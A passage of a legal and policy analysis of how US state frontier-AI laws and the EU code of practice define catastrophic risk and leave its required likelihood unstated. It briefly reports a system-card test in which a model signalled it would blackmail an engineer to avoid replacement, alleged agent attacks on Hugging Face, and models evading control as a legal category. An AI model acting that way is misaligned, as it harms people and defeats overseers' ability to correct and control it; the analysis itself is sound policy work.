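# From harm thresholds to pre-release risk assessment: how frontier AI developers judge "foreseeable and material" catastrophic risk

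## Background: harm thresholds, probability and the laws that join them

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that requires the largest developers of advanced AI to assess the "catastrophic risk" of a new model and to publish a summary of the assessment by the time they release it. All three set the harm threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does over $1 billion in damage to property. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union regulates the same kind of model but defines the risk more broadly and sets no casualty figure.

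A harm threshold, such as "more than 50 people", is the size at which an accident or attack becomes a catastrophe in law. After an incident, investigators can apply it easily by counting the dead and injured, and the developer has to report the incident to the state. Before a release, the developer has to judge the chance of an incident that has not happened and, for most models, probably never will. The only guidance on how large that chance must be is the phrase "foreseeable and material". None of the three laws contains a probability bar, meaning a stated likelihood above which a risk counts as material.

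### Severity and likelihood

In engineering, insurance and regulation, risk usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines it this way. The two parts vary independently. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) includes a passage from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that lists high or low probability and high or low impact as separate properties of an AI risk.

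A harm threshold specifies only the size of a harm, but assessing risk also requires its probability. Over the year after its release, hypothetical model A has a 1 in 20 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people. Model B has a 1 in 20 million chance of contributing to the same attack. Multiplying deaths by probability gives an expected toll of 3 for A and 0.000003 for B. The attack exceeds the 50-person threshold in both cases, so the threshold doesn't distinguish a model that most people would refuse to release from one that hardly anyone would worry about. Model C has a 1 in 2 chance of contributing to an accident that kills 40. Its expected toll of 20 is the highest of the three, yet the accident falls outside the definition (assuming few serious injuries). Expected deaths is only one way to combine size and probability, and people who particularly dread large disasters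 may prefer another.

Descriptions of catastrophic risk can easily leave out likelihood. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a September 2025 hearing on what became California's law, summarizes catastrophic risks as "those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". This summary omits likelihood, although the statute concerns a foreseeable and material risk of such harm, and it also omits serious injuries.

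### Which developers the laws cover

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "frontier" for the most capable foundation models. The three states chose computing power as their measure because a company can check it more easily than capability. Their laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 elementary calculations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, according to the statute's text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

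A second test, based on revenue, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. When releasing a model, every frontier developer has to publish some basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, but only large ones have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

Neither test measures how dangerous a model is. The figure of 10^26 was already in SB 1047, California's failed bill of 2024, when the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth as much computing power. The Assembly committee thought a smaller model might one day be able to cause a disaster, and that models at 10^26 "may end up being completely harmless". The European Union set its default ten times lower, at 10^25. Computing power is a convenient test because a company can know before it starts training whether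 the law will cover the model, and outsiders may be able to check. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both points when it reviews the definitions, which it must do every year starting by January 2027.

The revenue test drew more criticism. Late amendments to SB 53 raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that small companies can build risky models too. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and quoted the California report's warning against tests based on company size. The objection seems right about risk, since a company's revenue has no bearing on what its model can do. The test makes more sense as a judgment about who can afford the work, and the Assembly committee presented it as a way to put the heavier duties on better-resourced developers. The Legislature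 also conceded in the law's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this might call for further legislation.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how it behaves under set conditions. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model at release, usually with its evaluation results. The older term "model card" overlaps with it. The committee's analysis of SB 53 mentions an evaluation from the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Researchers let the model learn that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would resort to blackmail. A finding like this shows what a model did in a staged situation, but doesn't give the probability of anything happening outside the test. All three state laws let a developer put its mandatory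 transparency report inside a system card, although the committee complained that such documents "vary widely in detail and depth".

### From a vetoed bill to three statutes

SB 1047 was State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law. Its June 2024 version listed several "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It set no minimum number for "mass casualties". The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such a harm.

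An earlier draft offered developers an exemption if they could give reasonable assurance, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer has to train a model to test it, and the Assembly committee removed the exemption. An assessment just before release is easier because the model already exists, but the developer still has to judge the risk of an incident that hasn't happened.

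Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead the working group that produced the California report in June 2025.

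Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took up several of the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. SB 53 introduced the harm threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also replaced the ban on unreasonably risky releases with duties of disclosure, which changed the consequences of a vague standard of likelihood. A developer could have broken SB 1047 by releasing a model whose risk a court later found unreasonable, whereas SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow its own method for judging the risk.

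New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives its original harm threshold as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains California's definition of catastrophic risk and its computing test. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment also adopts California's revenue test and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Most of the changes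 weakened the law, but the new harm threshold covers smaller disasters. An attack that kills 60 people is large enough to meet it, but would not have met the original threshold unless it also seriously injured at least 40 others or did at least $1 billion in damage.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. Its harm threshold is the same as in the other two states, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, calls the whole definition "virtually identical" to theirs. Under the official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the annual audits do not begin until January 2028. The same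 date applies to the duty to publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to meet the Act's requirements. Under the code, developers should estimate how probable and how severe a harm is, and they decide what level of risk is acceptable.

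### Why legislators chose large, countable harms

The working group recommended that policymakers consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that already posed by earlier technology such as search engines. The Assembly committee used this idea to justify including three kinds of conduct in SB 53: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and escape from human control. The committee held that each of these once required expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could explain how to make one of them.

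Marginal risk had proved hard to put into law the year before. A draft of SB 1047 counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The committee noted that this might exempt a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have stabbed them just as easily without it. The exemption was then narrowed to cover only information that is already public, and SB 53 has a version of it.

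The focus on a few extreme events left out deepfakes, political persuasion, lost jobs, privacy and the concentration of the AI market, all of which the committee's analysis of SB 53 surveys. The definition of catastrophic risk covers only events that happen at a particular time and cause countable casualties or damage. Another amendment narrowed it by excluding falls in the value of a company's shares from property damage. Without that exclusion, a stock market fall could have passed the $1 billion threshold without any injuries or physical damage.

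Legislators also had to justify acting on harms larger than any an AI model had yet caused. The committee called this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues answered that sound policy can draw on modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm.

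The committee had some evidence of this sort. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialized training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In a 2022 experiment, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. These results show what AI can contribute to an attack, but they provide little evidence of how many people would attempt one or how often an attempt would succeed, both of which a probability estimate would have to include.

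This reasoning doesn't account for the number 50, and the committee's discussion of scope explains the choice of conduct but not the figures. Between June 2024 and September 2025, the casualty threshold changed from an undefined "mass casualties" in SB 1047 to 100 in New York's first version and then to more than 50 in SB 53. The lack of a probability is easier to understand. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how probable severe AI harms are, but conclude that California needs to develop its approach to governance regardless. Two legislators who put the chance of such an incident at 1 in 10 and 1 in a million could still agree that 50 deaths would be a catastrophe, so a casualty threshold was probably easier to write into the definition than a probability.

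## What the laws require before release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk, with three exclusions, in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code. New York and Illinois have since copied the definition almost word for word. The duties to assess, publish and report all use this definition.

### The definition, clause by clause

The sentence begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", whose legal meaning is a separate question. The rest describes the harm and the ways a model can cause it.

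In the text that AGORA reproduces, the risk has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Development, storage and use can create a risk before any customer has access to the model. For example, a thief might copy the stored weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and use them in an attack, which an assessment of customer misuse alone would miss.

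The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, though it doesn't have to be the main cause. Earlier in the legal definition, "material" describes the size of the risk, whereas "materially" describes how much the developer's activity adds to the harm. If a group that already has a working nerve agent uses a chatbot to translate a shipping label, an attack may be very likely, but the chatbot's contribution is trivial, so this use doesn't count as a catastrophic risk for the chatbot's developer.

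Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the harm threshold, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", but it defines property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data or stolen trade secrets could plausibly count toward the $1 billion. It is less clear whether income that businesses lose during a network outage would count, because the statute covers only damage to property or loss of it. The casualty threshold fell late in the legislative process, from 100 people in a July 2025 draft analyzed by California Assembly staff to more than 50 by the September 5 amendments.

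The harm has to arise "from a single incident". If a model helps 40 unconnected fraudsters steal $50 million each, the victims lose $2 billion, but no one theft comes near the threshold. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", and it's unclear whether coordinated attacks on five cities in one day would be one incident or five. The phrase probably applies to deaths as well as property damage, though a very literal reading could limit it to the property damage mentioned just before it. The list of dangerous model behaviors is attached to the same phrase, so if the phrase didn't apply to deaths, the definition would cover any 51 deaths to which a frontier model materially contributed, which can hardly be what the Legislature meant.

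That list has three entries, and the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of them:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
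- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a model that helps a human attacker with a weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The statute doesn't specify whose oversight counts, so a criminal who closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid arguably provides it. On that reading, the attack falls outside the second entry, however much damage it does. The Legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers with no condition about supervision, so lawmakers seem to have been concerned about more than the definition covers.

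Plain mistakes mostly fall outside the definition as well. Suppose a model that runs a chemical plant misjudges a pressure reading and 60 workers die. That isn't a cyberattack, and a careless error isn't usually murder, so the accident would probably count only if the model had also evaded someone's control. Evading control isn't a catastrophic risk by itself. A model that copied itself to an outside server and did nothing else would meet the third entry but not the harm threshold, and the developer would have to judge what it might do next.

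### Information that is already public

The most important exclusion for an assessment covers model outputs containing information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a public source other than a foundation model. For example, a recipe that also appears in a library textbook doesn't count against the model. A developer that relies on this exclusion needs to know something about baseline risk, meaning the risk that would exist without its model, so it has to search for what an attacker could find without the model.

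The exclusion applies only to information, so it is narrower than it may look. Much of a model's usefulness to an amateur comes from other kinds of help, such as finding out why an experiment failed or adapting a procedure to the equipment at hand. The exclusion also has little bearing on the second and third entries in the list, which concern what a model does.

"Substantially similar form" is harder to apply. A model might combine steps scattered across 30 public papers in four languages into one protocol for a dangerous procedure. The developer could argue that this reveals nothing new, because every step was already public. The better argument is probably that the protocol itself was not public in a substantially similar form, since the Assembly committee's case for regulating such help rested on the difference between finding facts and getting instructions.

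A developer also can't cite a rival's chatbot that already gives the same answer, because another foundation model isn't a qualifying source. This stops the baseline from rising each time a company releases a more dangerous model. It also means a company may have to assess information that anyone could get from a competitor's model, although it could still argue that its own model's contribution wasn't material.

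The other two exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government and harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The Second exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### What a developer has to write, publish and report

Section 22757.12 contains the duties, most of which apply only to large frontier developers. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. The central topic for a release decision is how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for telling whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These capability thresholds are levels of model ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. For instance, a company might set one at the point where a model can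 guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The statute allows several tiers of thresholds.

The framework must also describe how the developer applies safeguards in response to these assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and check whether safeguards work.

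SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so a company that rarely uses outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. The same wording applies to national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. It must do this "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can post the summaries on launch day, and no state agency has to read them first. Readers have no right to see the full assessments. The developer also has some say in when the duty arises, because its framework explains how it decides that a modification is substantial enough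 to require new disclosures.

Use inside the company doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger the public report. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. California's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries. A company may use a new model for months to write software or run experiments before selling access to it, and during that time the summaries may be the state's only information about the model's catastrophic risk.

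None of these provisions prescribes a calculation. A developer can comply without estimating a probability, as long as its framework describes a method and its summaries report the results. SB 53 also doesn't set a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. The closest it comes to a rule about acceptable risk is a legislative finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The finding explains the Legislature's purpose but doesn't impose a duty.

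A developer can, however, bind itself through its own framework, because it has to comply with it. If it promises there not to release a model above some level of risk and then breaks the promise, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The developer can also change the framework, and has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version and a justification. The text seems to allow a company to relax a threshold, release a model and explain the change three weeks later.

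### Why the definition is circular

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material," so likelihood is part of the definition. A developer that judges the chance of a qualifying incident to be immaterial has therefore found no catastrophic risk under SB 53. A law could instead define the harm alone and require developers to report how likely it is.

Leaving foreseeability aside, a catastrophic risk exists when the probability that a developer's activity will materially contribute to a qualifying incident is high enough to count as material. The statute doesn't set that threshold. The developer estimates the probability and, in practice, also decides the threshold, at least until a court or regulator disagrees. If it then announces that it found no catastrophic risk, readers learn only that it thinks the probability is below a threshold they don't know.

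A hypothetical model can guide a biology graduate through growing and releasing a dangerous pathogen, with instructions more usable than any public source provides. With safeguards in place, its developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people over the next year. This would count as a catastrophic risk to manage if the developer treats any chance above 1 in 10,000 as material, but not if its threshold is 1 in 100.

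The circularity also affects reporting after an incident. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If 60 people died in an attack that a developer had judged too improbable to be material, the developer could argue that there had never been a catastrophic risk to materialize. A court would probably be skeptical, since the deaths would be evidence that the judgment was wrong, though not proof, because one-in-a-million events do sometimes happen.

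Despite the circularity, other wording in SB 53 preserves some duty to assess risk. The framework must address capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and safeguards against "the potential for" such risks. These phrases apply before anyone has found that a risk is material. Even a developer that expects to find nothing must therefore examine the model's capabilities to know whether they could pose a catastrophic risk. If it finds no such risk, it must still publish a summary of that finding. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, which favors this broader reading.

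Section 22757.12 requires summaries of assessments of "catastrophic risk" from internal use, but section 22757.13, which sets up the channel for sending those summaries, describes the assessments as covering "the potential for catastrophic risk". A developer that wanted to report as little as possible would rely on the wording in section 22757.12.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer of the pathogen model would therefore risk breaking this rule if it published an unsupported claim that its model was harmless. On the wider reading, it would have to summarize its assessment of the dangerous capability and the results, wherever it drew the line, but it wouldn't have to disclose the figure of 1 in 1,000 or the line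 itself.

### New York before and after its amendment

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated harm and likelihood separately. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "critical harm" as an outcome, with a threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A separate rule addressed likelihood by barring a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

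The June text avoids this circularity. Under it, the pathogen model's 1 in 1,000 risk would have counted as a risk of critical harm whatever the developer thought of the number, assuming an attack large enough to meet the higher threshold. The developer would then have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than "material", but a developer that judged this wrongly would have broken the law by releasing the model.

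The June text also required developers to describe in detail how they would test for unreasonable risk, including whether someone could increase the danger by modifying the model, running it with more computing power or using it to create another frontier model. Developers had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The amended law has no such requirement.

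The ban was weaker in cases of human misuse, though. When a person carried out the attack, the harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it and the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them. Better design, security or safety measures also had to have been reasonably able to prevent that conduct. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls New York's standard narrower than California's. However, the explainer applies "probable consequence" to the harm, whereas the bill applied it to the attacker's conduct.

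On either reading, the phrase fits rare catastrophes badly, because few people would call an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance a "probable" consequence. The developer of the pathogen model could have argued that the ban didn't apply to it, even though bioweapons were one of the two dangers the bill was written to address. SB 53 has no such clause, and its definition probably covers more misuse than the original RAISE Act did, but it has no equivalent ban.

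Governor Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments became law on March 27, 2026. Her criticism was fair as applied to the term "unreasonable risk", but the wording that replaced it is just as unspecific about likelihood.

The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) differs from SB 53 in a few ways that bear on assessment. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The same office can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It might use this power to make developers state how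 likely they think a catastrophe is, although the statute's examples are more modest, such as having developers send their frameworks to the office.

New York imposes one condition on release. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statute lists what the statement must contain, which is the identity of the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, but nothing about risk.

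### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly kept California's verb, "approaches", in the framework duty. The law firm Latham & Watkins confirms that the three exclusions are also the same. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement like New York's. If developers want a different schedule for internal-use summaries, the state's emergency management agency must agree to it.

Besides the annual audits, which Latham & Watkins considers the biggest departure from the other two laws, Illinois requires developers to provide their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier to compare many reports at once, although software can compare probabilities only if developers include them.

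The Illinois duty to have a framework doesn't begin until 2028, but the clause on transparency reports has no delayed start date. Throughout 2027, then, Illinois appears to require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require. The gap should matter little in practice, since California law already requires large developers to have a framework.

### The European code, step by step

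Under the European Union's code of practice, developers first estimate a risk and then separately decide whether it is acceptable. They can therefore judge a risk to be real, small and acceptable. California's definition does not provide for that result.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are binding, so a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The signatories listed in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. The Act's rules began to apply to new models on August 2, 2025, and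 the Commission was to start enforcing them a year later, according to the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the risk assessment process in numbered commitments and measures. A developer must complete the full process at least once before placing a model on the market.

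**Identifying risks and writing scenarios (Commitment 2).** The developer lists the systemic risks that could stem from the model. The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The state laws have no equivalent for harmful manipulation. Measure 2.2 requires scenarios describing how the harm from each listed risk might come about. The developer chooses the number of scenarios and their level of detail, provided that both are "appropriate".

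**Analyzing each risk (Commitment 3).** The developer gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as historical incident data, forecasts and expert interviews, and evaluates the model itself. Measure 3.3 then requires risk modeling, which builds on the scenarios. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes risk modeling as anticipating how the scenarios might unfold after release. CSET adds that the steps inform one another, so a risk model should influence which evaluations a developer runs. For example, if the pathogen scenario depends on whether an amateur can keep a culture alive, the developer should test whether the model helps with that.

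Under Measure 3.4, developers "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, which the state laws do not require. Developers can give these estimates in numbers or in words. The chapter's examples include a matrix with a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage, the pair "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a single label such as "moderate".

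A single label may be enough to satisfy the measure. "Moderate" combines probability and severity in one word, and a reader can't recover either. Even "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10 to one company and 1 in 10,000 to another. The developer of the pathogen model could comply without writing down its 1 in 1,000 figure. But Samwald and colleagues also require "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", and the state of the art changes. If numerical estimates become normal among leading developers, a company that offers only adjectives may find it harder to argue that it has met the measure.

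**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1).** Acceptance criteria are the rules a developer uses to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. Each developer writes its own criteria and must justify them in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, much like the capability thresholds in SB 53. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The chapter mentions probability distributions as a possible format for this estimate.

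Tiers may include risk estimates, but they don't have to. Measure 3.4 requires a developer to estimate a probability, and Measure 4.1 requires it to take that analysis into account, but the rule for deciding whether a model is acceptable can refer to capabilities alone. A company could say that its model is acceptable because it is below the tier for bioweapons, without showing that the probability estimate affected the decision.

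The developer has to apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that testers missed some of its capabilities, that similar assessments have a poor record of accuracy, and that users will find ways around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at 70 percent on some test, and a model scores 60. If the developer thinks better prompting could add 15 points, it should treat the tier as already reached. The chapter doesn't specify the margin's size. It requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

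The criteria apply to each risk separately and also to the overall systemic risk. A model could pass on every individual risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and still fail because the risks together are too large. The state laws have no such combined test. They also don't let a developer count information from a rival model as already public, whereas the European chapter makes some allowance for models already in circulation. For example, it exempts a developer from the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

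**Proceeding or stopping (Measure 4.2).** A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before going further, which can mean holding the model back, restricting access or withdrawing a model already on the market. It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision.

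New York's June 2025 text also had a ban, but a court would have decided what was unreasonable. Under the European code, the developer applies a standard it wrote itself, though it must defend the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Before the model goes on the market, the developer must complete a report for the office with its risk estimates, a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the safety margins it used. Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the pathogen model, one such condition might be a publicly known way to get past its safeguards.

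## How likely a "foreseeable and material" risk has to be

Under the European code, the developer openly chooses how much risk is acceptable. In California, New York and Illinois, a catastrophe has to be likely enough to make the risk "foreseeable and material", but none of the three laws puts a number on that likelihood. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's text all define other terms, but not "foreseeable" or "material".

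No court, regulator or official guidance appears to have defined "foreseeable and material" by early December 2026. California's yearly review may not help, because the Department of Technology must consider only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, restates the statute. New York is the most likely source of an official definition, because its new oversight office can write rules to implement the act. But the office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

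Early disputes have been about other questions. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model in breach of its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). An outsider can argue about what OpenAI promised without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. In November California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", but its caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance law. That description is also one side's allegation about an attack that had already happened.

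Commentators haven't settled the meaning either. Goodwin repeats the phrase without explaining it. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* shortens it to "a foreseeable risk", and Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025) rewords it as a "foreseeable and physical danger". "Physical" can't be right, because SB 53 counts damage to intangible property.

Wording in other legislation offers two weak clues. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly used the phrase "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which sounds like a lower threshold than "material". California's whistleblower rules, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also use "foreseeable and material", but Goodwin notes that they protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Courts usually try to give each word some effect, and the extra words would add little if every material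 risk were already a substantial danger. "Material" may therefore mean something less than "substantial", although "specific" alone could explain the extra wording.

Judges interpreting an undefined term often look at how other areas of law use it. The cases below are only analogies, since none of them concerns these statutes.

### Foreseeability in negligence

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. In negligence cases, courts consider whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver's car left a Los Angeles street and hit a man in a telephone booth. The telephone company argued that it couldn't have foreseen the accident. California's Supreme Court left the question to a jury. It explained that a foreseeable harm has to be "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a reasonably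 thoughtful person to take it into account, but needn't be more likely than not.

This sets a low bar for AI developers, who already test their models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their executives have also publicly discussed the odds of disaster. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." That figure is about AI's future as a whole, not one model or incident. Still, a company whose chief executive has said this would struggle to argue that it had never considered catastrophe.

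A harm can be foreseeable and still too unlikely to require action. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and struck a woman on a quiet road. Players had hit balls onto the road only about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords accepted that the club could have foreseen such an injury but held that a reasonable club could disregard a risk that small. In the state laws, "material" probably similarly excludes dangers that people can imagine but don't need to plan for.

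### The Hand formula and "unreasonable" risk

*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was negligent if B was less than P × L.

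For an AI incident that kills 50 people, L is $650 million if each life is worth $13 million, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses when it weighs safety rules. (The statutory threshold is more than 50, but 50 makes the arithmetic easier.) If the yearly chance of the incident is 1 in 100, P × L is $6.5 million. Another round of safety work that cost $2 million and halved that chance for a year would prevent $3.25 million in expected losses, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the same work would prevent only $32,500 in expected losses, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

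But 50 deaths is close to the smallest catastrophe the laws cover. An engineered pathogen might kill a million people, making L $13 trillion. Even at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000, P × L would be $13 million, and halving the chance would justify spending $2 million. Under this formula, no single probability can separate risks that matter from risks that don't, because the cutoff depends on how far an incident's harm could exceed the threshold.

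The Legislature's finding about "due care" gives this analogy some support, because due care is central to negligence law. However, the formula includes the cost of precautions, which the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention. A developer might not be negligent for failing to reduce a large danger if nobody could afford to reduce it, but it would be odd to call that danger immaterial.

The formula fits "unreasonable risk" better, the standard in SB 1047 and in New York's original RAISE Act. According to an article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' client notes, the New York wording left questions open for later regulation or litigation. A court could have answered them by weighing the danger of a release against the cost of delaying it or adding safeguards. But the court would have needed a value for P, and Hand wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that statistics might in theory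 allow an estimate of probability but were never available.

### Materiality in securities law

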